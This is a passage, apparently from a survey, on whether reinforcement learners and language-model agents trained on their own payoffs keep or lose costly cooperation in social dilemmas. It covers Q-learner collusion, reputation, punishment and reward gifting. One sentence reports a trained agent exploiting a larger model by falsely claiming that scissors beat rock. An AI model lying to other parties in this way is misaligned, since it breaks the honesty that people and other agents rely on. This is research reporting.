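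When agents start each task with an empty memory, the effect of helping depends on whether the actor or its partner forgets. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that players can't maintain cooperation in Coins if they see only the current screen, because it doesn't show what the partner did before. In the helping game, a partner that forgets everything after each round can't respond to a refusal, so the effect of helping is $(-1, +3)$ at any discount factor. If only the actor forgets, the partner can still repay it, so helping can be mutually beneficial even though the actor doesn't know why it is receiving help.

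When a model has several copies, researchers also have to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose one copy of a language model gives an outside agent 3 at a cost of 1, and the outside agent later does the same for a different copy. If each copy is a separate actor, the first copy has acted altruistically. If all the copies count as one actor, that actor has a net gain of 2 and the exchange was mutually beneficial. If one copy helps another, treating them as a single agent leaves no recipient, so none of the four labels applies. The biological definitions don't specify which way to count, so researchers have to state whether they are measuring costs and benefits for a single copy or for all copies together.

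## Why learning from one's own reward should rule out costly help, and when it does not

An independent learner trains only on its own reward, so what other agents earn doesn't directly affect what it learns. It can still learn to help them when doing so raises its own return, as in the repeated helping game. Help that lowers its return should disappear during training.

Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which changes the policy in small steps towards a higher expected return. In its simplest form, the probability of each action changes at the rate

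$$\frac{d\pi^i(a \mid s)}{dt} = \pi^i(a \mid s)\,\bigl[Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)\bigr]$$

Here $V_i(s)$ is the average of the agent's own expected returns $Q_i(s,a)$, weighted by how often it takes each action. Learning makes actions with above-average returns more likely and the others less likely. Common variants of the method change how fast this happens, but when the agent has only two actions, they don't change which one becomes more likely.

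Learning settles when the probabilities of the agent's actions stop changing. All the actions it still takes then have the same expected return. An action it never takes might return more, but that action's probability would start to grow if the agent tried it even occasionally. If learning stays settled despite such trials, no available action returns more than the ones the agent already takes. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove roughly the converse for two common learning methods. They show that a set of policies is stable if every action the policies prescribe gives the agent taking it a strictly higher expected return than any alternative.

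A settled learner's actions therefore cost it nothing compared with its best alternative. Its actions can help or harm others, but they are never altruistic or spiteful, because both require a cost to the learner. Helpful actions are mutually beneficial and harmful ones are selfish, unless they make no difference to the learner's own reward. This applies to lifetime effects on the agent's own training reward, with the other agents' policies held fixed.

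In a single round of the helping game, helping gives the learner 1 less reward than refusing, whatever the partner does. Under the equation above, a learner that starts by helping in 50% of rounds would help in less than 1% after 5 units of time. In the repeated game, the same learning rule makes helping more common if the partner reciprocates and the discount factor is high enough.

### The parallel with natural selection

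Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to describe how strategies spread in a population. The probability of an action corresponds to the share of individuals that follow a strategy, and return corresponds to fitness. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) notes that a version with added noise approximately describes Q-learning, another common method, when agents choose higher-rated actions more often but not always. That result applies to agents that don't base their actions on earlier rounds.

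Suppose a share $p$ of a population helps, with cost $c$ and benefit $b$. If $r$ again measures how strongly helpers pair with other helpers, the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(rb - c)$$

Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if $rb > c$. With random pairing, $r = 0$ and helping dies out no matter how large the benefit is. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that cooperation also can't persist in a well-mixed population that plays the prisoner's dilemma only once.

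Two independent learners are like randomly paired individuals. When one helps, its partner is no more likely to help in that round, so $r = 0$. They also have no equivalent of shared genes, because neither learner's update uses its partner's reward.

### What breaks the argument

To learn, agents have to try actions that look worse, and some of those actions help others. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies pairs of Q-learners, which keep an estimate of each action's return and usually take the action with the highest estimate. If only one explores, the other settles on defection. The explorer mostly defects too, but its occasional cooperation gives it less reward than mutual defection would, and its partner more. In the helping game, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time would help in 5% of rounds, losing 0.05 per round on average and giving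 its partner 0.15. This is altruism, although it is only a by-product of exploration.

Too little exploration can also preserve costly help. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that two Q-learners that never explore can get stuck on mutual cooperation, even though either would gain by defecting.

Agents may also never settle on one rule. In one of the simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents learned which rule to use for responding to a partner's last move. They ended up cycling among several rules, including always cooperating, and the cooperation rate stayed close to 100%. An agent that always cooperates does so even after its partner refuses to help, so helping such an agent is altruistic for as long as that part of the cycle lasts.

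Shared parameters can correlate the agents' choices. If two copies of one network tend to make the same choice in the same round, a copy that helps will receive help more often than one that refuses. Helping then seems to raise a copy's own reward whenever $rb > c$, as it does between relatives, where $r$ measures how strongly the choices are correlated, $b$ is the benefit and $c$ is the cost. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, $r$ only has to exceed 1/3. But one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If a researcher switches one copy from refusing to helping and keeps the other's action fixed, the helper loses 1, so the help is altruistic when each copy counts as a separate actor. Even with shared parameters, $r$ is zero if the copies draw their actions independently and the learning method credits each action with the reward of the copy that took it.

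An agent may learn to take an action that lowers its total reward if it discounts later rewards more heavily than the researcher does. Suppose an action earns the agent 1 now and gives its partner 3, but the agent loses 2 after 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later loss counts as only 0.24, so the agent learns to take the action. If the researcher measures rewards without discounting, the agent ends up 1 worse off and the action is altruistic. If the action took 3 from the partner instead, it would be spiteful.

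A training reward that differs from the task reward has a similar effect. Including other agents' task rewards in it can make costly help worthwhile, and rewarding agents for finishing ahead can make costly harm worthwhile. If an agent's training reward is its own task reward minus its rival's, giving up 1 to make the rival lose 4 raises the agent's training reward by 3. The agent will learn to do this, and the act is spiteful when measured in task reward.

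Finally, an agent may help where helping doesn't increase its reward because it can't distinguish that situation from others where it does. When half of all partners reciprocate in the repeated helping game, a learner that can't identify them in advance will help everyone in the first round, because doing so increases its reward on average. If training then stops and the agent meets only partners that never reciprocate, its first-round help becomes altruistic.

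### Learners that cooperate without memory

The hardest case for the argument is a pair of independent learners that keep exploring, have no memory of earlier rounds and still cooperate most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found this in a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and decide whether to put them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and they split it equally.

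| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice gets $2g$ | Alice gets $g$ |
| **Alice defects** | Alice gets $2 + g$ | Alice gets $2$ |

Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by $2 - g$ and raises the other player's by $g$, whatever the other does. With $g = 1.8$, the player loses 0.2 and the other gains 1.8, so defecting gives a player more reward in any single round.

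Both players are Q-learners. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, a player updates its estimate for that action only:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\bigr]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The player picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza ran simulations with $\alpha = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, starting both players with very high estimates. The players learned to defect when $g$ was low, but when it was high they mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection.

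Suppose $g = 1.8$ and both players cooperate, earning 3.6 each. Alice occasionally tries defecting and gets 3.8, which slowly raises her estimate for defection. Once it passes her estimate for cooperation, she starts defecting regularly. Bob now gets only 1.8 when he cooperates, so his estimate for cooperation soon falls below his estimate for defection, and he defects too.

When both players defect, each gets 2 per round, and their estimates for defection drop quickly. Meanwhile, they rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperation stay close to what mutual cooperation used to earn. Cooperation soon has the higher estimate again, and both players return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" because the two players' estimates move together even though each explores independently.

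The argument against costly help assumes that learners respond to the actual returns of their actions, but these players respond to estimates formed at different times. Alice's estimate for cooperation comes mostly from rounds in which Bob also cooperated, and much of her estimate for defection comes from rounds in which he defected. She is in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, when she should be comparing her two options against the same behaviour by Bob.

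The coupling disappears if the players update their estimates for both actions after every round, using what the action they didn't take would have earned against the partner's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners come to play their dominant strategies in any game where every player has one. In this game, the dominant strategy is to defect.

More exploration also removes the coupling, because the players then update both estimates more evenly. For players that start with the same estimates and learn in very small steps, lasting cooperation is possible only if

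$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

| $g$ | Cost of cooperating | Benefit to the other player | Exploration rate at which cooperation disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 67% |

Below the limit, the outcome depends on the starting estimates, some of which still lead to lasting defection. With $g = 1.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that when cooperation does last, both players prefer it about 99% of the time. Geng and colleagues derive the same limit in the form $1 - \sqrt{c/b}$ and stress that defection remains the better action throughout.

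### Whether this cooperation is costly

If we hold Bob's actions or his current policy fixed, Alice's cooperation is altruistic. With $g = 1.8$, it lowers her reward by 0.2 and raises his by 1.8. Bob has no memory, so his current policy can't respond to what she did. But he is still learning, so her behaviour changes his future policy.

If Alice defected permanently, Bob would learn to defect as well, except in the 5% of rounds when he explores by cooperating. Alice would then earn about 2.09 per round, compared with about 3.51 when both mostly cooperate, and Bob's average would fall from 3.51 to 1.99. When we count its effect on Bob's learning, Alice's cooperation as a whole is mutually beneficial compared with permanent defection.

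A single act of cooperation is harder to classify, because it can be mutually beneficial at one moment and altruistic at another. Alice gains 0.2 by defecting once, but she loses 1.6 in each additional round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. Ignoring discounting, cooperating is therefore better for her if defecting would cause more than an eighth of an extra round of mutual defection on average. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one defection lowers Bob's estimate for cooperation by about 0.09. This may make him defect if his two estimates are close, but is less likely to if they are far apart.

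Permanent defection may not be Alice's best alternative either. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, tested whether a Q-learner would do better by being more cooperative. Mutual cooperation paid each player 2 and mutual defection paid each 1. If only one defected, the defector got 2.5 and the other lost 0.5. A biased player added a small amount to its estimate for cooperation before comparing it with its estimate for defection. Compte averaged 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds, all starting from estimates that favoured defection.

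| Bias towards cooperation | Biased player's average | Unbiased partner's average | Effect of the bias (biased player, partner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.16 | 1.16 | |
| 2% | 1.38 | 1.41 | +0.22, +0.25 |
| 4% | 1.45 | 1.56 | +0.29, +0.40 |
| 6% | about 1.40 | 1.66 | +0.24, +0.50 |
| 8% | about 0.49 | 1.89 | −0.67, +0.73 |

The approximate figures follow from how often both players cooperated, because every other outcome gives the two of them a total reward of 2. Compared with no bias, a bias of 2% to 6% is mutually beneficial and one of 8% is altruistic. Unbiased players cooperated with each other in only 16% of rounds. They often got stuck defecting until both tried cooperating at the same time. A slightly biased player makes these spells of defection rarer and shorter, but a strongly biased one keeps cooperating while its partner exploits it.

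In Conjeaud's simulations, an agent can gain by exploring more than its partner. It discovers sooner that defection pays, and exploits the partner until the partner catches up. When the agents' owners choose exploration rates to maximise their own payoffs, they tend to choose higher rates than would be best for the pair. Some of the cooperation at lower rates therefore earned the agent less than its best alternative would have. But Conjeaud also proves that, whenever neither owner can gain by changing their agent's exploration rate, both earn more than they would from mutual defection.

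These findings are compatible. Compte's players started out defecting, so a more cooperative player could gain by helping the pair escape mutual defection, whereas Conjeaud's high explorer gains from a partner that is already cooperating.

### Whether it lasts

Xu and Zhao show that, in games including the prisoner's dilemma, memoryless learners that keep exploring at a small constant rate stop cooperating in the long run. A series of single exploratory moves eventually leads them from any other resting point to mutual defection, but leaving it takes at least two such moves close together. As exploration becomes rarer, the long-run share of time they spend on anything but mutual defection falls to zero.

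However, the long-run outcome can take too long to observe. In Xu and Zhao's simulations of price competition, the time needed to reach the competitive outcome grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. They attribute the delay to exploration of unprofitable actions. Each update adds the discounted value of the highest current estimate to the reward, so trying a bad action can raise its estimate above what the action is worth. The agents have to unlearn these inflated estimates, but further exploration keeps restoring them. Xu and Zhao consider this repeated inflation the real cause of lasting cooperation, and the coupled cycles only a visible sign of it.

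Their result is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's because the assumptions differ. Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and make exploration very rare, while Banchio and Mantegazza keep exploration fixed and make the learning steps very small. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derives exactly how the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting as they stop experimenting. The outcome also depends on how agents explore. As Xu and Zhao describe his results, cooperation can survive if agents are less likely to try actions they estimate to be much worse, because they then rarely test defection after it has done badly.

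The argument that these learners won't give costly help may therefore be right about their eventual behavior but a poor guide to their behavior in any practical amount of training.

### Learners with memory

Q-learners that remember the previous round can make their cooperation depend on what the partner did. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects if they did different things. When both players use it and one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes an early study in which reinforcement learners sustained cooperation this way.

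In the helping game, an actor that refuses to help a partner following this strategy gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round. The lifetime effect of helping on the actor is therefore $2\gamma - 1$, or 0.8 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The partner gains 3 at once and 1.8 from the next round. The help is therefore mutually beneficial, with an effect of $(+0.8, +4.8)$, as the argument predicts for settled learners. Geng and colleagues find that learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift if $\gamma > c/(b-c)$, which is 0.5 here. They can't settle on tit-for-tat, because a learner facing that strategy does better by always cooperating if it values future rewards enough, and by always defecting otherwise.

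Always defecting is stable too, so learners may never start cooperating even when it would earn them more reward. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that learners can move from always defecting to cooperating under self-play, where both players use the same table of estimates. With $g = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the proof for learners that don't explore works as follows.

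1. Both players start by defecting. Their estimate for defecting again falls towards 5, the value of permanent mutual defection. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started above 5, it eventually becomes the higher one and they try cooperating.
2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. If their estimate for cooperating at that point started between 6.5 and 9, it becomes the higher one.
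3. Both players now cooperate after either kind of matching round, which is win-stay, lose-shift. Continued cooperation is worth 9, so they have no reason to switch again.

The proof also assumes that the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection starts below 6.5. If exploration is rare and learning steps are small, the players still reach cooperation with high probability. But in simulations where each player took the lower-rated action 20% of the time, the players never reached cooperation in any run.

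Self-play matters because both players share one table and so change their policy at the same moment. With separate tables, the first player to try cooperating would probably meet a defector and lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the shared table, but they cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time.

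*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies separate learners that explore at a constant rate. These learners never settle permanently on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time they spend on each. They predicted that the learners would spend more time on the strategy that random fluctuations are less likely to overturn. To compare the strategies, they measured the gap between the estimates for the two actions in the situation where, under each strategy, those estimates are closest. Over 13,680 combinations of settings, this rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure of accuracy where always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

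In the helping game with very rare exploration, the gap is 1 when both players always defect, because helping costs 1 and earns nothing in return. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the gap is $2\gamma - 1$, the amount an actor gains by helping, which is always less than 1. The rule therefore predicts that separate learners will spend more time defecting at any discount factor, even though helping would be mutually beneficial once both had learned it. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game with $g = 1.8$ and an exploration rate of 10%, cooperating costs much less relative to its benefit, and the rule predicts mostly cooperation when the discount factor is above about 0.31.

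## Simulation experiments with agents that learn only from their own reward

The proofs that independent learners stop giving costly help mostly concern small games. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural-network agents in three larger games from *Melting Pot 2.0*. The agents shared no parameters and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds.

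The three games were Cleanup, Externality Mushrooms and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, up to seven agents pick apples from six patches. Apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left in the patch, and a patch never regrows once the agents have picked every apple in it.

Willis and colleagues began with one agent and added the others gradually, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, which left every agent worse off.

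The researchers' explanation is that the agent that picks an apple gets all of the benefit, while the whole group shares the cost of slower regrowth. Suppose picking one more apple now prevents 4.5 apples from growing later, which the agents would have shared equally. In a group of four, the picker loses 1.125 future apples to gain 1, so leaving the apple is mutually beneficial. In a group of five, the picker loses only 0.9, so leaving the apple is altruistic. These classifications assume that nobody else takes the apple. If another agent would pick it immediately, leaving it is altruistic in a group of any size, unless the agent that left it later gains enough to make up for the lost apple.

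Cleanup had no such collapse. In one recording, three of the seven agents cleaned the river at the start, left when apples appeared and came back only when apples stopped growing. Their cleaning as a whole was probably mutually beneficial, because apples don't grow when the water is too dirty. It is less clear that each of the three gained by taking part, since two agents cleaning at the same time are enough to reduce the pollution.

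### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis and colleagues then measured how much the agents had to share before they would cooperate. Each of the $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ therefore trains on

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

With $s = 1$, the agents are independent learners that train only on their own rewards, and with $s = 1/n$, they all train on the group's average reward. The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share $s$ at which every agent still does better by cooperating.

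In the researchers' public goods example, each player has 1 dollar and chooses how much to put into a fund. The fund multiplies each player's contribution by $k_1$ up to a certain amount and by a smaller number, $k_2$, above it. All the players then split the fund equally. Contributing one more dollar at rate $k$ costs the player $1 - k/n$ and gives the others $(n-1)k/n$ in total. The player's training reward changes by

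$$-s\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) + (1-s)\frac{k}{n} = \frac{k}{n} - s$$

so contributing is worthwhile when $s < k/n$. With five players, $k_1 = 3$ and $k_2 = 2$, players contribute nothing if they keep more than 60% of their rewards. They contribute up to the point where the rate falls if they keep between 40% and 60%, and everything if they keep less than 40%. The self-interest level for full cooperation is therefore 0.4. In task reward, contributing is altruistic compared with keeping the money at every value of $s$.

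This calculation isn't possible in the larger games, so Willis and colleagues started with selfishly trained agents, lowered $s$ in steps and kept training them. They looked for the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not significantly below its best average.

| Game | Estimated self-interest level | Average group reward at the lower limit | Average group reward at the upper limit |
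| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 540 | 295 |
| Cleanup | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,613 | 4,173 |
| Externality Mushrooms | None, because sharing didn't raise the total | | |

These levels also give a rough ratio of benefit to cost. An action that costs the actor $c$ and gives the others a total of $B$ raises the actor's training reward if $B/c > (n-1)s/(1-s)$. Cooperation in Commons Harvest therefore seems to have given the others between 2.5 and 3 apples for each apple the actor gave up, at least for the cooperative behaviour that was hardest to learn. In Cleanup, the range is 2 to 2.5.

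The estimate for Cleanup depends on the statistical cutoff. The average at $s = 0.29$ was below the best with a p-value of 0.06, which is significant at the researchers' cutoff of 0.1 but not at the more common 0.05. Using 0.05 would move the estimate up to between 0.29 and 0.33. The starting point also matters, since agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of $s$ than agents that had already learned to be selfish in a group.

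To check that the games were real dilemmas, Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and cooperative policies in different numbers and measured the average reward of each type and the group's total. In Commons Harvest, an agent always earned less by using the cooperative policy, but the total went up. The other agents must therefore have gained, so cooperation was altruistic compared with the selfish policy, over one episode and with the other agents' policies fixed. Cleanup also met the researchers' definition of a dilemma, but the definition only requires an agent to earn more by using the selfish policy in at least one mix. Cooperation in Cleanup was altruistic in at least one mix and may have been mutually beneficial in others.

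After training with shared rewards in Cleanup, one agent cleaned full time and picked no apples. It earned no task reward, and its training reward came entirely from apples the other agents picked.

In Externality Mushrooms, agents generally earned more with the cooperative policy, under which they ate more green mushrooms, so the game was not a dilemma. Eating green mushrooms makes more of them grow, and an agent gains when the others eat those later. Cooperating was therefore mostly mutually beneficial over an episode. A possible exception is when four of the five agents already cooperate. The fifth agent's cooperation then lowers the group's total reward, so if that agent still gains, the others must lose and its behaviour is selfish.

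### Language models trained on their own payoffs

A language model might behave differently from a new neural network because it has already learned from human writing and often starts out cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives further training. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own payoffs, with each model playing against itself. Their method scored each game's payoffs relative to the average from other games with the same random draws.

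The models played three games, each for ten rounds. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall what they had read about it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players propose how to divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to a player. In the third, Trust-and-Split, they divide 10 coins. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins at 10 each and the other at 1 each. The players exchange messages before making their proposals.

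In Trust-and-Split, if both players claim all the coins, each gets 5 coins. A player with the losing hand can instead claim none. It then loses 5 coins worth 1 each, and its partner gains 5 coins worth 10 each. The immediate effect is $(-5, +50)$, which is altruistic. If the partner does the same in other rounds, both players earn far more than they would by claiming everything.

All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were more cooperative at first but lost this cooperation during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models did better than greedy play for a while before becoming greedy. The Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs in those games and never had a cooperative phase. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models truthfully told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

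Piche and colleagues then tried a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action at step $t$ in proportion to the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If recent steps have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that harm the partner. The agent therefore learns to return both help and harm. It needs its partner's rewards during training, so it isn't strictly an independent learner, but it doesn't need them afterwards.

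Piche and colleagues report each player's average payoff per round, so we can calculate how an agent's play affects both players. The table compares cooperative or reciprocal play with greedy play against the same partner. The cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split trained on the sum of both players' payoffs, and those in Split No-Comm followed a fixed rule. The reciprocal agents trained with Advantage Alignment.

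| Game | Agent's play | Partner's play | Effect on the agent | Effect on the partner | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperative | Greedy | −10.0 | +23.1 | Altruism |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperative | Cooperative | −0.7 | +32.4 | Altruism |
| Trust-and-Split | Reciprocal | Reciprocal | +11.6 | +15.4 | Mutual benefit |
| Split No-Comm | Cooperative | Greedy | −14.2 | +59.2 | Altruism |
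| Split No-Comm | Reciprocal | Reciprocal | +23.3 | +27.8 | Mutual benefit |

These labels apply to a whole game with the partner's policy fixed. They fit the theory because ordinary training removed cooperation where it was altruistic, but cooperation lasted where the partner's reciprocity made it mutually beneficial. A new agent trained on its own payoff against a fixed reciprocal agent learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the researchers left unchanged, it learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. This change in behaviour was selfish because it raised the agent's payoff and lowered its partner's.

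Even with the remedy, two of eight Qwen runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text.

### Reputation

Reciprocity can also work between agents that rarely meet again. In indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps one partner gets a good reputation, and others then help it. The help is still altruistic in its immediate effect, so an experiment has to follow the helper into later meetings with other agents to find out whether it gains.

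Geng and colleagues studied Q-learners that see a partner's reputation with probability $q$ and treat unknown partners as good. Helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. If agents always refuse to help partners with a known bad reputation, they can settle on helping the rest only when $\gamma q > c/b$, where $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, $c$ is the cost to the helper and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This condition holds when the lifetime effect of helping on the helper, $\gamma qb - c$, is positive. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, helping is mutually beneficial if others see reputations more than 37% of the time. Below that, helping is altruistic and the learners stop doing it.

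The rule for assigning reputations matters more when agents must also learn how to treat bad partners. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) tested several rules with 500 Q-learners that played one-round prisoner's dilemmas with random partners.

| Rule | Reputation for refusing a bad partner | For refusing a good partner | For helping a bad partner | For helping a good partner | What the learners did |
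| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image Scoring | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defected |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defected |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperated |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperated |

Two of these four rules worked, and both let an agent refuse a bad partner without losing its own good reputation. Under Image Scoring, an agent loses reputation for such a refusal, which discourages it from treating defectors differently from cooperators. Geng and colleagues got cooperation under Image Scoring because their agents always refused bad partners and only had to learn what to do with good ones.

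*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) divided 50 Q-learners into groups of 45 and 5, and ran each simulation 50 times for 250,000 interactions. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, some rules that could sustain cooperation in theory often failed to produce it, though the rule called Stern Judging came close to its theoretical level of cooperation. At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, Stern Judging's results depended heavily on how many agents' initial estimates favoured cooperation.

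A group's cooperation rate doesn't always show who benefits. In a companion paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) applied Stern Judging within groups and Image Scoring between them. The agents often learned to cooperate in a way that benefited only the majority. Both papers compare the two groups' average payoffs, which shows this inequality but not how a single act affects the helper. Chiva Gil reports only cooperation rates. Geng and colleagues found that selective help is stable only when it is mutually beneficial over the helper's lifetime, so it probably was mutually beneficial where it lasted, but neither experiment measured this directly.

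*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Q-learners with public reputations started cooperating only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or a bonus based on introspection. Chiva Gil found that the learning method makes a large difference. Cooperation took over only after enough agents had begun to help selectively, and methods with noisier updates reached that point more easily.

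### Punishment

Agents can also make helping worthwhile by punishing those that refuse, but they need a reason to punish. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) gave five independent learners the option to punish after each round of a prisoner's dilemma. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3. Punishing a defector also earned the punisher a bonus of 7 in one version and 12 in the other.

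With the smaller bonus, punishing a defector has an immediate effect of $(-3, -3)$ compared with not punishing, so it counts as spite. Agents never learned to punish defectors, and cooperation failed in all the populations. This happened even where agents could choose partners by reputation, which might have rewarded punishers later. With the larger bonus, the effect is $(+2, -3)$, so punishing counts as selfishness. Agents learned to do it, and all the populations came to cooperate.

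These labels are based on a task reward that includes the bonus. Dasgupta and Musolesi say the bonus could also represent an internal motivation, in which case it belongs only in the training reward. Punishing a defector would then have an immediate effect of $(-10, -3)$ in both versions, and the agents would have learned spite because their training rewarded it.

The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times but report reward only as a population total. Populations in which outsiders punished cooperated more, while those in which partners punished each other earned a higher total reward because they eventually punished less. The totals don't show whether an individual punisher gained from the cooperation that followed, so they aren't enough to classify punishment by its effects over the punisher's lifetime.

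In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) built punishment into the agents instead of rewarding punishers with a bonus. A network estimates which of the other agents' actions would hurt an agent most, and agents punish those actions according to a fixed rule. They punish less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced defection.

In their public goods game, five players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a pool that is tripled and split equally. Compared with keeping the 1, contributing lowers the player's own reward by 0.4 and raises the others' total reward by 2.4, so it is altruistic. If each of the other four fines a non-contributor $\delta$, contributing changes the player's own reward by $4\delta - 0.4$, so it is mutually beneficial when $\delta$ is above 0.1.

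In simulations, everyone contributed when the fine was at least 0.3, at every punishment cost tested. With a fine of 0.2, everyone contributed only if punishing cost 0.4 or less. Contributing raised a player's reward by 0.4 at that fine, so the remaining failures came from learning rather than a lack of incentive. Tang and colleagues suggest that high punishment costs make cooperation harder to learn.

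The method also produced cooperation in four grid games, including Coins. Ordinary independent learners that had punishment as an extra action mostly failed to cooperate. But Tang and colleagues report group totals that leave out both the fines and the reward that punishers gave up to impose them, so the punishers may have done worse than those totals suggest. Their agents also couldn't learn to stop punishing. The experiments therefore show that learners respond to fines, but not that they would choose to give up reward to punish others.

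### Gifts of reward

Agents that can transfer reward can give it in return for help. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, so a gift is altruistic at that step compared with giving nothing. In the other version, each agent has a separate gift budget for the episode. A gift then has an effect of $(0, +1)$, which helps the recipient without reducing the giver's reward, although the giver can't use the same budget again.

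An independent learner should stop making zero-sum gifts unless they change what the recipient does. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) therefore focuses on coordination games, where agents can settle on either a good or a bad outcome. Suppose two agents are stuck earning 1 each when they could earn 3. If a gift of 1 moves them to the better outcome for just one round, the giver comes out 1 ahead and the recipient 3 ahead, so the gift is mutually beneficial. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the recipient does best by keeping the gift and defecting.

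Agents can also give gifts automatically. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2024 paper on zero-sum gifting, each agent divides its reward among itself and the others according to its estimated relationship with each. If a neighbour gives an agent 30% of its reward, and the agent gives up 1 so that the neighbour can earn 5, the agent gets 1.5 back. Helping is mutually beneficial if these transfers count as task reward. If the transfers exist only in training, helping is altruistic, as cooperation was in Commons Harvest when agents trained on shared rewards.

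The size of a transfer has to suit the game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) discusses a method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. For two players, the token must be worth at least

$$\max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}$$

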